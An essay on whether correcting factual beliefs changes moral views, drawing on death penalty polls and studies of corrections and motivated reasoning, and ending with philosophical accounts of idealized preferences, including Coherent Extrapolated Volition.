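Suppose 100 people support the death penalty and believe that it deters murder. A criminologist shows them good evidence that it does not, and 60 of them accept the evidence. Only 15 of those 60 supported the death penalty because they thought it saved lives, and those 15 stop supporting it. A second criminologist speaks to another 100 supporters and convinces only 15 that the death penalty does not deter murder. Deterrence was the main reason all 15 supported it, so they stop supporting it too. A pollster who asked only about support for the death penalty would get the same result from both groups.

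The first audience mostly accepted the facts and kept their moral view, while the second mostly rejected the facts. Rejecting good evidence may be a sign of motivated reasoning. Accepting it and keeping the same moral view can be reasonable. For example, someone may think that murderers deserve to die whatever the effect on crime. But if that person had always cited deterrence as the reason for supporting the death penalty, deterrence was probably a rationalization.

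### Do corrections backfire?

In 2010, Brendan Nyhan and Jason Reifler reported that a correction can strengthen the belief it is meant to correct. They gave people mock news articles, some of which included a correction. Conservatives who read that Iraq had no weapons of mass destruction became more convinced that such weapons had been found there. Nyhan and Reifler called this a "backfire effect". They suggested that when people argue against an unwelcome correction, they remind themselves of reasons for their belief and end up holding it more firmly.

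The backfire effect became famous, but other researchers have mostly failed to find it. Wood and Porter (2019), in *The Elusive Backfire Effect*, tested corrections on 52 issues in five experiments with more than 10,100 people. They chose the kinds of polarized issues on which people should be most likely to resist correction. For example, they paired a Republican congressman's claim that President Obama stood for an unqualified right to abortion with figures showing that abortions had fallen during his first term. None of the corrections backfired, and people generally moved towards the facts.

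Corrections didn't move everyone equally far. Nyhan, Porter and colleagues report in *Taking Fact-checks Literally But Not Seriously?* that the response to the correction varied with ideology on about 80 percent of the issues. Wood and Porter told Poynter (2016) that people are especially happy to accept a correction that contradicts the other side, and that they were not dismissing the research on motivated reasoning. But unequal movement is weaker evidence of motivated reasoning than backfire would be, because people who start with different beliefs can reasonably respond differently to the same correction.

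The best-known evidence about capital punishment has a similar problem. In Lord, Ross and Lepper's experiment, supporters and opponents of the death penalty said they had become more certain after reading one study on each side. Velez and Liu (2024), in *Confronting Core Issues*, point out that these participants were describing changes in their own views. Later researchers who measured attitudes directly did not find them becoming more extreme. People who have just read a study they think is bad may feel surer of their position but report the same attitude as before. Guess and Coppock also found no such polarization in three large experiments on gun control, the minimum wage and capital punishment.

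### How much bad news does it take?

People may also resist the first few unwelcome facts and give in only when more keep coming. In *The Affective Tipping Point*, Redlawsk, Civettini and Emmerson (2010) looked for the amount of contrary information at which people stop defending an evaluation and begin to revise it.

Researchers recruited 207 adults in eastern Iowa and analysed data from 189 of them. Each person spent 25 minutes in a simulated presidential primary with four invented candidates from their own party. Headlines about the candidates came and went on a screen, and participants clicked on the ones they wanted to read. After about seven minutes, they rated each candidate from 0 to 100. From then on, each new item about their favourite had a 0, 10, 20, 40 or 80 percent chance of being altered to conflict with the participant's own views. For example, a voter who supported abortion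 rights might read that her favourite opposed them.

By the end, ratings of the favourite had fallen only in the 40 and 80 percent groups. Redlawsk and colleagues then fitted a curve relating ratings to the share of unwelcome information in what people had actually read. On this curve, ratings rise until the share reaches about 13 percent, then fall. They are lower than they would have been with no unwelcome information only when the share is above about 28 percent.

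Other measurements fit the idea that people were defending their favourite at first. People took about half a second longer to read an unwelcome item than a welcome one of the same length. Those who read a little bad news later recalled more good things about the candidate than anyone else. Negative feelings such as nervousness and distress increased with the amount of bad news, then fell somewhat among those who read the most, few of whom still voted for their original favourite. Redlawsk and colleagues suggest that growing anxiety eventually makes people consider the information more carefully, but accept that their data cannot establish this.

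The evidence for the decline is much better than the evidence for the rise. The three groups with the least altered information did not differ reliably from one another, and the part of the equation that produces the early rise could be due to chance (p = 0.09). Even in the group with no altered items, an average of 15.5 percent of what people read conflicted with their views, because few voters agree with any candidate about everything. That is above the supposed turning point of 13 percent, so the random assignment provides little evidence about what happens below it.

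The result is less surprising without the early rise. A voter who learns that her favourite candidate disagrees with her on one or two issues out of ten has no strong reason to think less of him, since she may have expected about that much disagreement.

The experiment was also about candidates, not moral issues. Participants had known these politicians for seven minutes, whereas someone may have opposed the death penalty for 30 years. Redlawsk and colleagues expect that voters in a real campaign would need far more negative information to change their minds. Participants also had no reason to doubt what they read about invented people, so the experiment shows how liking responds to facts that people accept, not whether they accept unwelcome facts. Nobody appears to have published a direct replication, so there is no good reason to expect a turning point near 13 percent elsewhere.

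### The issues people care about most

Perhaps corrections rarely backfire because researchers choose issues that matter more to them than to their participants. In *The Fairest Test*, Velez says that he wanted to give motivated reasoning "its most generous possible test", so he first asked each person what they cared about.

Velez and Liu asked people to describe an issue deeply important to them. GPT-3, a language model, then wrote questions to measure each person's position on that issue, along with arguments for or against it. The table shows how the arguments affected people's attitudes in five experiments. In the fifth, people read a milder argument, a hostile one or an unrelated text.

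| Experiment | What people read | Strength of attitude | Certainty |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Brief arguments for and against | No clear change | No clear change |
| 2 | Brief arguments for and against | No clear change | Lower |
| 3 | A paragraph against their position | Lower | No clear change |
| 4 | A hostile attack on their position | Higher | Higher |
| 5 | A milder argument against it | No clear change | Lower |
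| 5 | A hostile attack on it | Higher | No clear change |

Only the hostile arguments made people's attitudes stronger. In the last two experiments, Velez and Liu used new measures that left more room for strong attitudes to become stronger, and they measured how far people would defend their view instead of how certain they were. These changes might explain why the results of the fourth experiment differ from those of the first three. But they cannot explain the difference between the two groups in the fifth experiment, because both groups answered the same questions.

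People therefore seem able to hear a calm argument against one of their most important views without becoming more extreme. The hostile texts may have had their effect because people felt insulted and exaggerated their position in reply. However, real disputes about abortion or executions are often hostile, so this kind of polarization may be more common in everyday life than in experiments with polite corrections.

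These experiments used arguments about people's positions and measured attitudes, so they do not show whether people would accept an unwelcome fact about the issue they care about most. Research on corrections suggests that people usually would, at least in part.

### Accepting the fact and keeping the attitude

The second step fails more often. Nyhan and colleagues ran two experiments during the 2016 presidential campaign, when party loyalties are especially strong. In the first, people read a news article about Donald Trump's convention speech, in which he suggested that crime was rising. Some versions added a fact-check stating that the homicide rate in 2015 was half what it had been in 1991. In one of these versions, Trump's campaign chairman, Paul Manafort, replied that the figures were wrong. In another, he also claimed that the FBI, which supplied the figures, was politically biased.

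The second experiment, held on the night of a televised debate, tested a correction of Trump's suggestion that Michigan and Ohio were losing jobs. Unemployment had fallen in both states.

Both fact-checks made people's beliefs more accurate, even among Trump's supporters. The first one worked even when Manafort's reply followed it. But neither had any measurable effect on what people thought of Trump.

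Hopkins, Sides and Citrin (2019) found much the same with immigration. Americans who were given the correct figures lowered their exaggerated estimates of how many immigrants there were, but their attitudes to immigration hardly changed.

Neither result means that people were irrational. A Trump supporter may have chosen him for his views on taxes or judges, and one false statement about crime would not affect those reasons. Someone who wants less immigration because she worries about wages may not care whether immigrants make up 13 or 25 percent of the population.

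People can also accept a fact but interpret it to fit their view. Nyhan and colleagues describe research by Gaines and others on the Iraq war, in which Democrats and Republicans updated their beliefs about events fairly accurately but interpreted those events differently. Similarly, a conservative who learns that crime has fallen since 1991 could credit tougher policing and longer sentences, and so continue to approve of harsh punishment for a new reason.

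Coherence models seem to predict that a change in one belief will spread to others, as it did in the three-belief network described earlier. But in *Do Belief Systems Exhibit Dynamic Constraint?*, Coppock and Green (2022) report survey experiments in which changing one political attitude did not necessarily change related ones, even among people whose attitudes fitted together well to begin with. Views that are correlated in a survey may therefore influence each other less than the correlation suggests.

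Some corrections may change moral judgments by too little for experiments to detect. Suppose a correction lowers people's belief that executions deter crime by 10 points on a 100-point scale, and each point of lost belief lowers their support for executions by a fifth of a point. Support should then fall by only 2 points. If people's answers have a standard deviation of 30 points, researchers would need about 3,500 people in each group to have an 80 percent chance of detecting the change. Many experiments are smaller than this, so they may find no measurable effect even when people reason correctly from a belief that matters only a little to their judgment.

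### Statistics or consistency?

Facts about the death penalty seem to change some people's support for it. In *What information shapes and shifts people's attitudes about capital punishment?*, Miske, Schweitzer and Horne (2019) analysed answers from 405 people to compare two ways of arguing against three common beliefs: that murderers deserve to die, that executions deter crime, and that executions cost less than life imprisonment.

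One group read summaries of research from the Death Penalty Information Center. They read, for example, that 88 percent of experts surveyed rejected the idea that executions deter murder. The other group read arguments that each belief conflicts with something else most people think. The argument about cost was that people do not normally think money should decide whether someone lives or dies, and it left the belief that executions are cheaper unchallenged.

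There was some reason to expect the second approach to work better. If people support executions because they think murderers deserve them, statistics about cost and crime may seem irrelevant. And in earlier research by Horne and others, people revised a general moral principle after considering just one dilemma in which they disagreed with what the principle implied.

People who read the statistics supported the death penalty less afterwards than people who read the appeals to consistency. Everyone rated three statements before and after reading, and agreement on a seven-point scale fell by 0.68 points among those who read the statistics and by 0.25 points among those who read the appeals to consistency. The statistics' advantage was smallest on questions about retribution, as one would expect if people who think murderers deserve death consider the facts irrelevant.

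Miske and colleagues had no group that read nothing or an unrelated text, so some of the decline in both groups may come from answering the questions twice or from guessing what the researchers wanted. The three repeated statements covered deterrence and cost as well as retribution, so the fall of 0.68 points is partly a change in factual beliefs. The lower overall support among people who read the statistics is better evidence that the second step occurred.

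It is less clear that the statistics only corrected an error. The National Research Council had judged the research uninformative either way, so people who read the text on deterrence may have replaced one overconfident belief with another.

A second survey by Miske and colleagues suggests why some corrections might have little effect. Of 184 people, 28 percent agreed at least somewhat that innocent people on death row were responsible for their own convictions. Supporters of the death penalty were more likely to think so. Someone who believes this could accept every fact about wrongful convictions and still not see them as a serious objection to the death penalty. The belief resembles the tendency to blame innocent victims. The survey does not show whether support for executions causes the belief or the belief causes the support.

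In the torture surveys described earlier, support also dropped after people read that torture often takes weeks or months. Like the death penalty statistics, this was information about the practice itself, and its relevance was obvious. The facts in the 2016 fact-checks were much less directly related to whether someone should vote for Trump. This difference may explain why attitudes changed toward torture and the death penalty but not toward Trump, but nobody has compared the two kinds of fact directly.

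### Do people know what would change their minds?

Researchers usually have to guess which facts ought to matter to a person. In the working paper *Are Preconceptions Postconceptions?*, Lilley and Wheaton (2024) instead asked people, surveying 2,000 Americans about nine issues: affirmative action, climate change, crime in cities run by each party, economic mobility, gun control, the Olympics, police shootings, taxes on the top 1 percent, and transgender women in sport.

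Each person considered five of the nine topics, chosen at random, and began by guessing a fact about each. On crime, for example, participants read that New York and Los Angeles, the two largest cities with Democratic mayors, averaged 6.7 murders per 100,000 people in 2020. They then guessed the average for Fort Worth and Jacksonville, the two largest cities with Republican mayors. That average was 13.5, according to UCLA Anderson Review's *Closely Held Political Beliefs Often Immune to Conflicting Information*.

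What happened next depended on which of three groups the computer had randomly chosen for that person on that issue.

| Group | What people did next | Average answer, compared with control |
|---|---|---|
| Control | Gave their views | – |
| True fact | Learned the true figure, then gave their views | No clear difference |
| Hypothetical fact | Said what their views would be if the figure were each of three numbers, one of them true | Clearly different |

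On crime, participants gave their views on whether the policies of Democratic mayors lead to crime, and whether the justice system should imprison fewer people and focus on rehabilitation. People who imagined learning that the Republican cities had 13.5 murders per 100,000 gave answers more sympathetic to Democratic mayors than the control group did, but people who actually learned it answered just like the control group.

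Across the nine issues, people said that the facts would change their views, but on average learning the facts did not change them. Lilley and Wheaton interpret this gap as motivated reasoning. Their design partly addresses the objection about different starting beliefs, because participants had said how much the fact should matter. Distrust of the source does not obviously explain the gap either, because both groups considered a figure from the same source, such as the FBI or NASA, and their guesses had also been about what that source reported.

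The gap was wider when the fact was unwelcome. It appeared mainly among Republicans for murder rates and mainly among Democrats for facts that conflicted with left-wing views. One such fact was that 26.4 percent of the people police shot dead from 2015 to 2020 were Black. Most people, especially Democrats, had guessed a higher figure. When Lilley and Wheaton analysed each issue separately, they found a statistically significant gap on five of the nine.

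### Other reasons for the gap

People in the hypothetical group said what they would think if the murder rate were 3, then 8, then 13.5. Seeing all three numbers may have made them feel that their answers ought to vary. The people who learned the true figure saw only that number and had nothing to compare it with. Like the people who read two stories about Mark side by side, the hypothetical group could see what the researchers had changed, so they may have overstated how much the facts mattered to them.

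If motivated reasoning played no part, we might expect people to overstate their response to welcome and unwelcome facts equally. They overstated it more for unwelcome facts, which fits motivated reasoning. But Lilley and Wheaton classified a fact as unwelcome to one side if it was further from that side's typical guess than from the other side's. Unwelcome facts were therefore also more surprising, and people may overstate their response more when a number is more surprising, so surprise could also explain the difference.

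People may also reconsider whether a fact should change their minds once they learn that it is true. The murder rates of four cities in a single year are weak evidence about the effects of mayors' policies. A participant who agreed too quickly that the figure would change her mind might notice this weakness only after learning that the figure was true. Noticing it would improve her reasoning, unless she looks for such flaws only in facts she dislikes, which is the selective search that Kunda describes.

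Whatever the cause, people in this survey were poor judges of which facts their views depended on. This affects the "even if" questions that Liu and Ditto used to identify inherent moral evaluations. Someone who says that capital punishment would be acceptable if it prevented violent crime may still oppose it after becoming convinced that it does. Liu and Ditto would count her as judging the policy by its results, even though her objection does not depend on them. If many people overestimate how much the facts would change their views, inherent evaluations are more common than the answers to these questions indicate.

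### Committing to an answer beforehand

At the end of the survey, Lilley and Wheaton told the hypothetical group the true figures and asked for their actual views. Each issue had two questions, and people had given hypothetical answers to only one. A week later, the researchers asked everyone both questions again.

| When people answered | Question they had answered hypothetically | Related question |
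|---|---|---|
| After learning the true figure | Little or no gap | Nearly as large a gap as among people who had not committed themselves |
| One week later | A substantial gap, but smaller than on the related question | A large gap |

Stating a view in advance made people much more likely to change their minds in light of the fact, but only when they faced the same question again. A man who had said that a murder rate of 13.5 would make him think better of Democratic mayors' policies mostly kept to this when he learned that the figure was true. But his view of rehabilitation barely changed if he had not said in advance what he would think about it.

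The effect also faded within a week, and the evidence that any of it lasted is mixed. Lilley and Wheaton scored the answers in two ways, and the difference between the two questions was statistically significant under only one of them.

They call this "tying people's hands". It may not have made anyone reason better. In a plan registered under the same title, Lilley and Wheaton (2021) state that a benefit limited to the original question would suggest a "demand effect", meaning that people were giving the answer the survey seemed to call for. Someone who has just told a researcher that a fact would change her mind looks foolish if she then ignores it. She can avoid this by repeating her earlier answer, without reconsidering her other beliefs about crime. This would also explain why the effect weakened after a week, when many people had probably forgotten what they had said.

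### Moral questions and factual ones

Lilley and Wheaton describe all of their outcome questions as being about "normative beliefs", which would normally mean beliefs about what is right or what people should do. But the list in their registered plan is more varied. It has 18 questions, two for each issue. Eight ask about policies, such as whether the government should ban assault weapons or raise taxes on the top 1 percent. At least five others ask about matters of fact:

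- whether human activity is the main cause of global warming
- whether gun control is an effective way to reduce violent crime
- whether the policies of Democratic mayors lead to crime
- whether luck and connections matter more than hard work
- whether most wealthy people owe their wealth to inheritance or family privilege

Others are mixed. Whether the police are "systemically racist" depends partly on what they do and partly on what counts as racism. The two Olympics questions are whether Michael Phelps is the greatest swimmer and the greatest Olympic athlete of all time. These are judgments of merit, but hardly moral ones.

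The main results combine all of these questions, so they do not cleanly test whether a moral view follows a corrected belief. When someone learns that 19 of the 20 hottest years on record have occurred since 2000, and still denies that humans are warming the planet, she has failed to draw one factual conclusion from another. If she accepts that humans are responsible, she may still oppose higher taxes to prevent warming because she thinks they would cost too much. Analysing the eight policy questions separately would show whether people also overestimate how much the facts affect their views on what should be done.

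## Can the correction of factual errors still explain moral progress?

One common explanation of moral progress is that people's moral views improve because they give up false factual beliefs. Suppose a village burns a woman as a witch because the villagers believe she killed three children by magic. When they learn that the children died of diphtheria, they stop burning witches. Only their factual beliefs have changed, since they already thought it was wrong to kill innocent people.

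On this account, the villagers' moral view changed because they lost a belief that supported it. The change counts as an improvement because the villagers now act in a way that fits their own values better, so no one has to decide whose values are correct. The account also helps moral realists, who think that some moral beliefs are objectively true. If critics object that people disagree too much for there to be moral truths, realists can reply that many moral disagreements are really about facts and would shrink if everyone knew them.

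The account is most defensible when it allows that some moral disagreements are not factual and that progress can happen in other ways. Buchanan and Powell distinguish ten types of moral progress in *The Evolution of Moral Progress* (2018). Correcting factual errors is not one of them, but it could contribute to several. One type is "proper demoralization", in which people rightly stop condemning something harmless, such as lending money at interest. Another is a better understanding of which beings matter morally, which might come from learning what whales can feel.

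Buchanan and Powell also care about how a change comes about. In 212 the emperor Caracalla extended Roman citizenship to all free men in the empire, possibly just to collect more taxes and recruit more soldiers. Buchanan and Powell are willing to call this moral progress, but not "in the robust sense", which requires people to use or improve their moral capacities, such as the ability to appreciate a moral argument. The villagers would meet this stricter standard if they reasoned from the news about diphtheria to the conclusion that burning the woman was wrong, but not if they stopped because a king threatened to fine them.

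Other philosophers put less weight on facts. According to Buchanan and Powell, Michele Moody-Adams thinks moral progress consists mainly or entirely in better moral concepts, as when people realize that equality applies between men and women as well as among men. Someone could make this kind of progress without learning anything new about the world. Elizabeth Anderson appears to define moral progress as gaining true, or at least justified, moral beliefs. Buchanan and Powell themselves count better moral reasoning as a type of progress, and they cite Richmond Campbell and Victor Kumar on greater consistency among moral judgments.

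### When the judgment comes first

Reverse influence is a problem for both claims of the error-correction account. Suppose some villagers hated the woman long before the children died, and believed she was a witch because they hated her. The challenge can be set out in six steps:

1. Some people first judge that an act is right or wrong, and then adopt a factual belief because it fits that judgment.
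2. Their judgment may not depend on the belief, so correcting the belief need not change the judgment.
3. If someone refutes their reason, they can find another.
4. If their moral view changes for some other reason, their factual belief may change to fit it.
5. A false belief and a moral view can therefore disappear together even though losing the belief did not cause the moral change.
6. So the disappearance of the false belief does not, by itself, explain the moral change or certify it as an improvement.

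The villagers who hated the woman might accept that the children died of diphtheria and then accuse her of poisoning a well. If they later came to like her, they might also stop believing in her magic. A historian who saw both changes in the village records could easily conclude that medicine had ended the burnings.

There is some evidence for each of the first four steps, but less for how often they occur together. The essays in Liu and Ditto's study changed readers' factual beliefs with moral arguments alone, which supports the first step and, to some extent, the fourth. The second step is true of pure rationalizations, but in a coherence model, correcting a factual belief should still weaken the moral judgment a little.

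Moral views can also change the facts themselves. Buchanan and Powell give the example of a persecuted group forced into slums. Poor living conditions then seem to confirm that its members spread crime and disease, and their oppressors use this belief to justify excluding them. The belief is hard to correct because it may be partly true. The slum may really have more disease, but the oppressors are wrong about the cause. Buchanan and Powell also acknowledge the growing research on motivated reasoning and on false beliefs that survive correction.

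### What correction can still achieve

Kunda's account implies that people who rationalize still need credible reasons. If the villagers stop blaming magic and allege poison instead, someone can test the well. Each refutation leaves them with fewer claims to make, and may leave them with none that would persuade a court.

But people who are corrected on the facts may also retreat to a reason that no evidence can refute. Radelet and Akers (1996), in *Deterrence and the Death Penalty: The Views of the Experts*, point out that no research can show whether murderers deserve to die. If a supporter of executions gives up the deterrence argument and appeals to desert, their position is more secure than before, and the correction has clarified the disagreement without reducing it.

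Correction may do more to change the minds of bystanders. Suppose ten villagers hated the woman and invented the accusation, and ninety believed it because they trusted the ten. For the ninety, the accusation is a supporting belief, so the news about diphtheria can persuade them to stop the burning even if the ten still want it. The next generation, who never knew the woman, may also believe in witches only because adults told them witches exist. The same false belief can be a rationalization for the people who started a practice and a real reason for those who continued it. This reply fails if the ninety also learned from the ten to hate the woman, since they would then have the same motive to look for a new accusation.

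The final reply is that the cause of a belief is different from its justification. Even if the burnings stopped only because the ten died, the woman had killed nobody and burning innocent people is wrong, so the village improved. This is a good argument, but it includes a moral premise. Nearly everyone accepts that burning innocent people is wrong, but many supporters of the death penalty reject the corresponding premise that executions are justified only if they prevent crime. The error-correction account was attractive because it seemed to avoid choosing between values like these.

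Cofnas (2020) argues that the convergence of different cultures on liberal values does not, by itself, support moral realism or its denial. In his view, one of the processes behind this convergence does not track the truth, because moral beliefs based on empathy are open to the evolutionary debunking argument that people would have evolved to hold them whether or not they were true.

### How to recognize a supporting belief

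If the same belief can be a reason for one person and a rationalization for another, the error-correction account has to be tested case by case. The two possibilities lead to different predictions.

| What to check | If the belief supports the moral view | If the belief is a rationalization |
|---|---|---|
| Does the view change when people accept a correction? | Yes, as far as it depended on the belief | No |
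| Do people then give a new reason? | Not usually | Often |
| Which changed first? | The belief | The moral view |
| Do uncommitted people change more than committed ones? | Not if both relied on the belief equally | Yes, if only the uncommitted relied on it |

None of these checks is decisive alone. A view that rests on three beliefs may barely change when one of them is corrected. A reason someone mentions only after a correction may be new, or she may always have had it and seen no need to mention it. Researchers should ask for people's reasons beforehand and let them answer in their own words, since people readily agree with any argument for their own side. The order in which two beliefs change is informative only if researchers follow the same individuals, or if one belief changes long before the other. Committed people may also change their minds less because they know more about the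 subject.

### Would Americans change their minds about executions?

American opinion on the death penalty is a useful case because pollsters have asked about both the policy and the facts for decades. Gallup polls found that support for executing convicted murderers rose from 42 percent in 1966 to 80 percent in 1994. Support has since fallen to 49 percent, the first result below half since 1971, as Jones (2026) reports in *U.S. Death Penalty Support Drops Below Majority Level*.

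Measured support for the death penalty depends partly on whether pollsters ask online or by telephone. Pew Research Center's *Most Americans Favor the Death Penalty for Those Convicted of Murder* (2026) reports 66 percent support in an online survey in July 2026. When Pew ran telephone and online surveys at about the same time in 2019 and 2020, support was 9 to 13 points higher online. Support in Pew's online surveys has also risen by 6 points since 2021, so the most recent part of the decline in Gallup's polls is uncertain.

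People who support the death penalty are more likely to believe that it deters serious crime. In Pew Research Center's *Appendix* (2026), 50 percent of supporters and 17 percent of opponents say that it does. This corresponds to a correlation of about 0.3, half as strong as in the imaginary poll of Nebraskans. The gap between supporters and opponents is 26 points among Republicans and 26 points among Democrats, so party loyalty cannot be the whole explanation. But about half of supporters do not say that the death penalty deters serious crime, while 90 percent call it morally justified, so deterrence cannot be a supporting belief for many of them.

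Ellsworth and Ross (1983), in *Public Opinion and Capital Punishment*, surveyed 500 people in Northern California, of whom about 59 percent supported the death penalty and 31 percent opposed it. Respondents knew little about the facts, and said their attitude would stay the same if their beliefs about deterrence turned out to be wrong. They also tended to endorse every reason on their own side. Ellsworth and Ross concluded that the respondents' attitudes did not come from a set of reasoned beliefs, and may have been an emotional expression of how respondents saw themselves politically.

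Gallup's respondents seemed more willing to change their minds. In 1986, Gallup asked people whether they would favour the death penalty if new evidence proved that it did not deter murder, and support dropped from 70 to 51 percent. In 1991, support dropped from 76 to 52 percent in response to a similar question. Radelet and Akers infer from these results that belief in deterrence is a major reason for public support.

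The results of the two surveys conflict less than the conclusions drawn from them. In 1991, about two thirds of the death penalty supporters Gallup polled said they would still support the death penalty even if executions did not deter crime, and about one third said they would not. Even that third may be too high, since Lilley and Wheaton found that people overestimate how much facts will change their views. When Gallup asked supporters in the same poll for their reasons, only 13 percent mentioned deterrence. Some of the others may have taken it for granted, since someone who says that murderers deserve to die may also assume that executing them does some good.

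Another mistaken belief may matter as much as the belief in deterrence. Radelet and Akers note that people often wrongly believe that a murderer who isn't executed will be free after a short prison sentence. When Gallup offered life imprisonment without parole as the alternative in 1991, support for the death penalty fell from 76 to 53 percent, almost exactly as much as it fell on the assumption that executions don't deter murder.

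### Did supporters find a new reason?

If deterrence was a rationalization, people who stopped believing in it should have found another reason to support executions. There is some sign that they did. In 1972, when the Supreme Court struck down the death penalty laws then in force, Justice Thurgood Marshall suggested that evidence would have little effect on people who wanted retribution. Clarke, Lambert and Whitt report in *Executing the Innocent* that supporters' main stated justification has since changed from deterrence to retribution.

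A change like this could happen without anyone switching from one reason to another. If people who cared about deterrence stopped supporting executions, the remaining supporters would mostly be people who cared about retribution. But support rose for most of the two decades after 1972, so such departures are unlikely to be the main explanation for that period.

Gallup's later polls show what percentage of supporters gave each reason in their own words.

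| Reason for supporting the death penalty | 1991 | 2001 | 2003 | 2014 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| An eye for an eye, or the punishment fits the crime | 50 | 48 | 37 | 35 |
| Murderers deserve it | – | 6 | 13 | 14 |
| It deters others or sets an example | 13 | 10 | 11 | 6 |
| It stops murderers from repeating the crime | 19 | 6 | 7 | 7 |
| It saves money | 13 | 20 | 11 | 14 |

The first two reasons are both about retribution. Their combined share stayed at about half of supporters throughout, although some people may have given both. Fewer people mentioned preventing crime over time, but there was no matching rise in retribution. These polls therefore give little support to the idea that people swapped deterrence for retribution after 1991. Most supporters were not relying on deterrence in the first place, or at least did not say they were.

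Opponents of the death penalty rarely rely on deterrence either. In 2014, 40 percent of them said it is wrong to take a life, 17 percent mentioned wrongful convictions, and only 4 percent said that the death penalty does not deter murder.

### Which changed first?

Americans' belief in deterrence fell sharply between the mid-1980s and the early 2000s. In a 1986 Gallup poll, 61 percent believed that the death penalty deters murder. If the answers to the poll's hypothetical question were accurate, losing this belief would have lowered support for the death penalty by 19 points. By 2011 only 32 percent believed in deterrence, a drop of nearly half, so support should have fallen by nearly half of 19 points, or about 9 points. This assumes that everyone whose support depended on deterrence believed in it, and that the people who lost the belief were typical of those who had held it.

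| Gallup poll | Believe it deters murder (%) | Predicted support (%) | Actual support (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| January 1986 | 61 | 70 | 70 |
| June 1991 | 51 | 67 | 76 |
| 2004 | 35 | 62 | 64 |
| May 2006 | 34 | 62 | 65 |
| October 2011 | 32 | 61 | 61 |

The prediction for 2011 is exactly right, but this may be a coincidence. Between 1986 and 1991 belief in deterrence fell by 10 points while support rose by 6, so something else must have strongly influenced support. Crime is an obvious candidate. Gross and Ellsworth (1994), in *Hardening of the Attitudes*, describe rising crime rates and politicians who kept promising to "get tough on crime". As crime later fell, support might have fallen too, whatever people thought about deterrence.

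The early figures also count against the idea that a moral change produced the factual one. Americans were losing their belief in deterrence while their support for executions was growing, so they can hardly have lost the belief in order to justify opposing executions. Moral approval did not start to fall until much later. Gallup found that 65 percent of Americans called the death penalty morally acceptable in May 2004, after most of the decline in belief in deterrence, and 65 percent still did in May 2011. By May 2026 this had fallen to 52 percent.

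People's moral views may have been slow to adjust to the facts, although a delay of this length would be surprising if many of those views depended on deterrence. The two changes may also have had little to do with each other. National figures cannot settle this, because they do not show whether the people who stopped believing in deterrence are the same people who later turned against executions.

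### A new generation

Young adults have had less time to commit to a position, so their views should be easier to change. They do support the death penalty less. In Gallup's 2026 poll, 39 percent of people under 30 supported it, compared with 54 percent of people aged 50 and over, according to Mediafax's *Americanii s-au răzgândit după jumătate de secol*.

Disbelief in deterrence does not seem to explain this difference, because young people are the least sceptical about deterrence. In Pew Research Center's survey, 46 percent of people aged 18 to 29 say that the death penalty deters serious crime, compared with 37 percent of each older age group. Yet they are also the most likely to call the death penalty morally wrong, at 36 percent, compared with 26 percent of people aged 65 and over.

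A different fact may have influenced younger people. Gallup's explanation, in The Spokesman-Review's *Do Americans support the death penalty?* (2024), is that they first encountered the issue when many states were suspending or abolishing executions, often after courts had sentenced innocent people to death. In Pew Research Center's survey, 78 percent of the youngest group and 70 percent of the oldest say there is some risk of executing an innocent person. The two groups differ more about race, with 58 percent of the youngest and 47 percent of the oldest saying that Black people are more likely than white people to be sentenced to death for similar crimes.

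These beliefs may support people's opposition to the death penalty, but they could also be effects of it. In Gallup's older figures, national support for the death penalty did not appear to follow beliefs about innocence closely. The share of Americans who believed that an innocent person had been executed fell from 73 percent in 2003 to 59 percent in 2009, yet support was 64 percent in October 2003 and 65 percent in October 2009. A better test would be to follow young people from before they form a view, and record whether they learn about wrongful convictions before or after they come to oppose executions.

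### Was it an error?

The error-correction account also requires the abandoned belief, that the death penalty lowers the murder rate, to be false. Most criminologists think it is. Radelet and Akers surveyed 67 current and former presidents of three academic societies for criminology and law, and 84 percent said that the death penalty does not lower the murder rate. But a later review by the National Research Council found that the research does not show whether it does.

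Both sides have claimed more than the research could support. In 1975 the economist Isaac Ehrlich estimated that each execution had prevented eight murders. A panel of the National Academy of Sciences strongly criticized his methods. But Fagan (2006) says in *Death and Deterrence Redux* that supporters of the death penalty kept accepting new studies of this kind uncritically, while the criticisms attracted little public attention.

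If the National Research Council is right, people who corrected their beliefs about deterrence would have become less certain. But in Gallup's polls, the share of people with no opinion about deterrence fell from 7 percent in 1985 to 4 percent in 2011.

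## Does asking what people would want "if we knew more" remove the problem?

Some AI theorists hope to decide what a very powerful AI should do by correcting for people's errors. In the best-known proposal, *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, Yudkowsky (2004) argues that such an AI should act on humanity's extrapolated volition, meaning what people would want under better conditions, and not simply on what they ask for now.

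His simplest example is a man called Fred, who wants a diamond and asks for box A because he thinks the diamond is inside, when it is actually in box B. Giving Fred box A would not really help him, since he would have chosen box B if he had known.

Yudkowsky asks what humanity as a whole would wish if we "knew more, thought faster, were more the people we wished we were" and "had grown up farther together". The AI would act on these wishes where they strongly agree from person to person.

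Asking what people would want if they knew more seems to solve the problem of reverse influence, but whether it does depends on what "knowing more" means. Suppose a Nebraskan believes that executions deter murder mainly because she approves of executions. She may never correct this belief herself, but an AI that knew whether executions deter murder could work out what she would want if she knew it too.

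### Full-information accounts

Philosophers had already asked a similar question about individuals. According to full-information accounts, what is good for a person is what she would want if she were fully informed. Sobel (2009), in *Subjectivism and Idealization*, gives the example of a woman who desperately wants to marry her high school sweetheart and doesn't know that they are incompatible. Loeb (1995), in *Full-Information Theories of Individual Good*, explains that such accounts are appealing partly because they make a person's good depend on something in her rather than on a standard she may have no reason to care about.

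The accounts differ over how the person becomes informed. In 1979 the philosopher Richard Brandt asked which of her desires would survive "cognitive psychotherapy", in which she repeatedly and vividly thinks about the relevant facts. In 1986 Peter Railton instead imagined a version of her who is already fully informed and makes no errors of reasoning, and asked what this adviser would want her actual self to want. crazy88, the pseudonymous co-author of an essay comparing these accounts with Yudkowsky's proposal, explains why the adviser is useful. Someone who wants to see a film should look up when it starts, but a fully informed version of her would not want to, because she would already know.

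Sobel (1994) argues in *Full Information Accounts of Well-Being* that relying on such an adviser is unworkable. In crazy88's summary, Sobel's first objection is that a person's ideal selves at different times may give conflicting advice. He also thinks that people can judge some lives only by living them, and that living one life can make a person unable to judge another fairly. Erasing the adviser's memory between lives might solve this, but she might judge the lives badly or even go mad when all the memories returned. An adviser used to perfection might also think her ordinary self would be better off dead.

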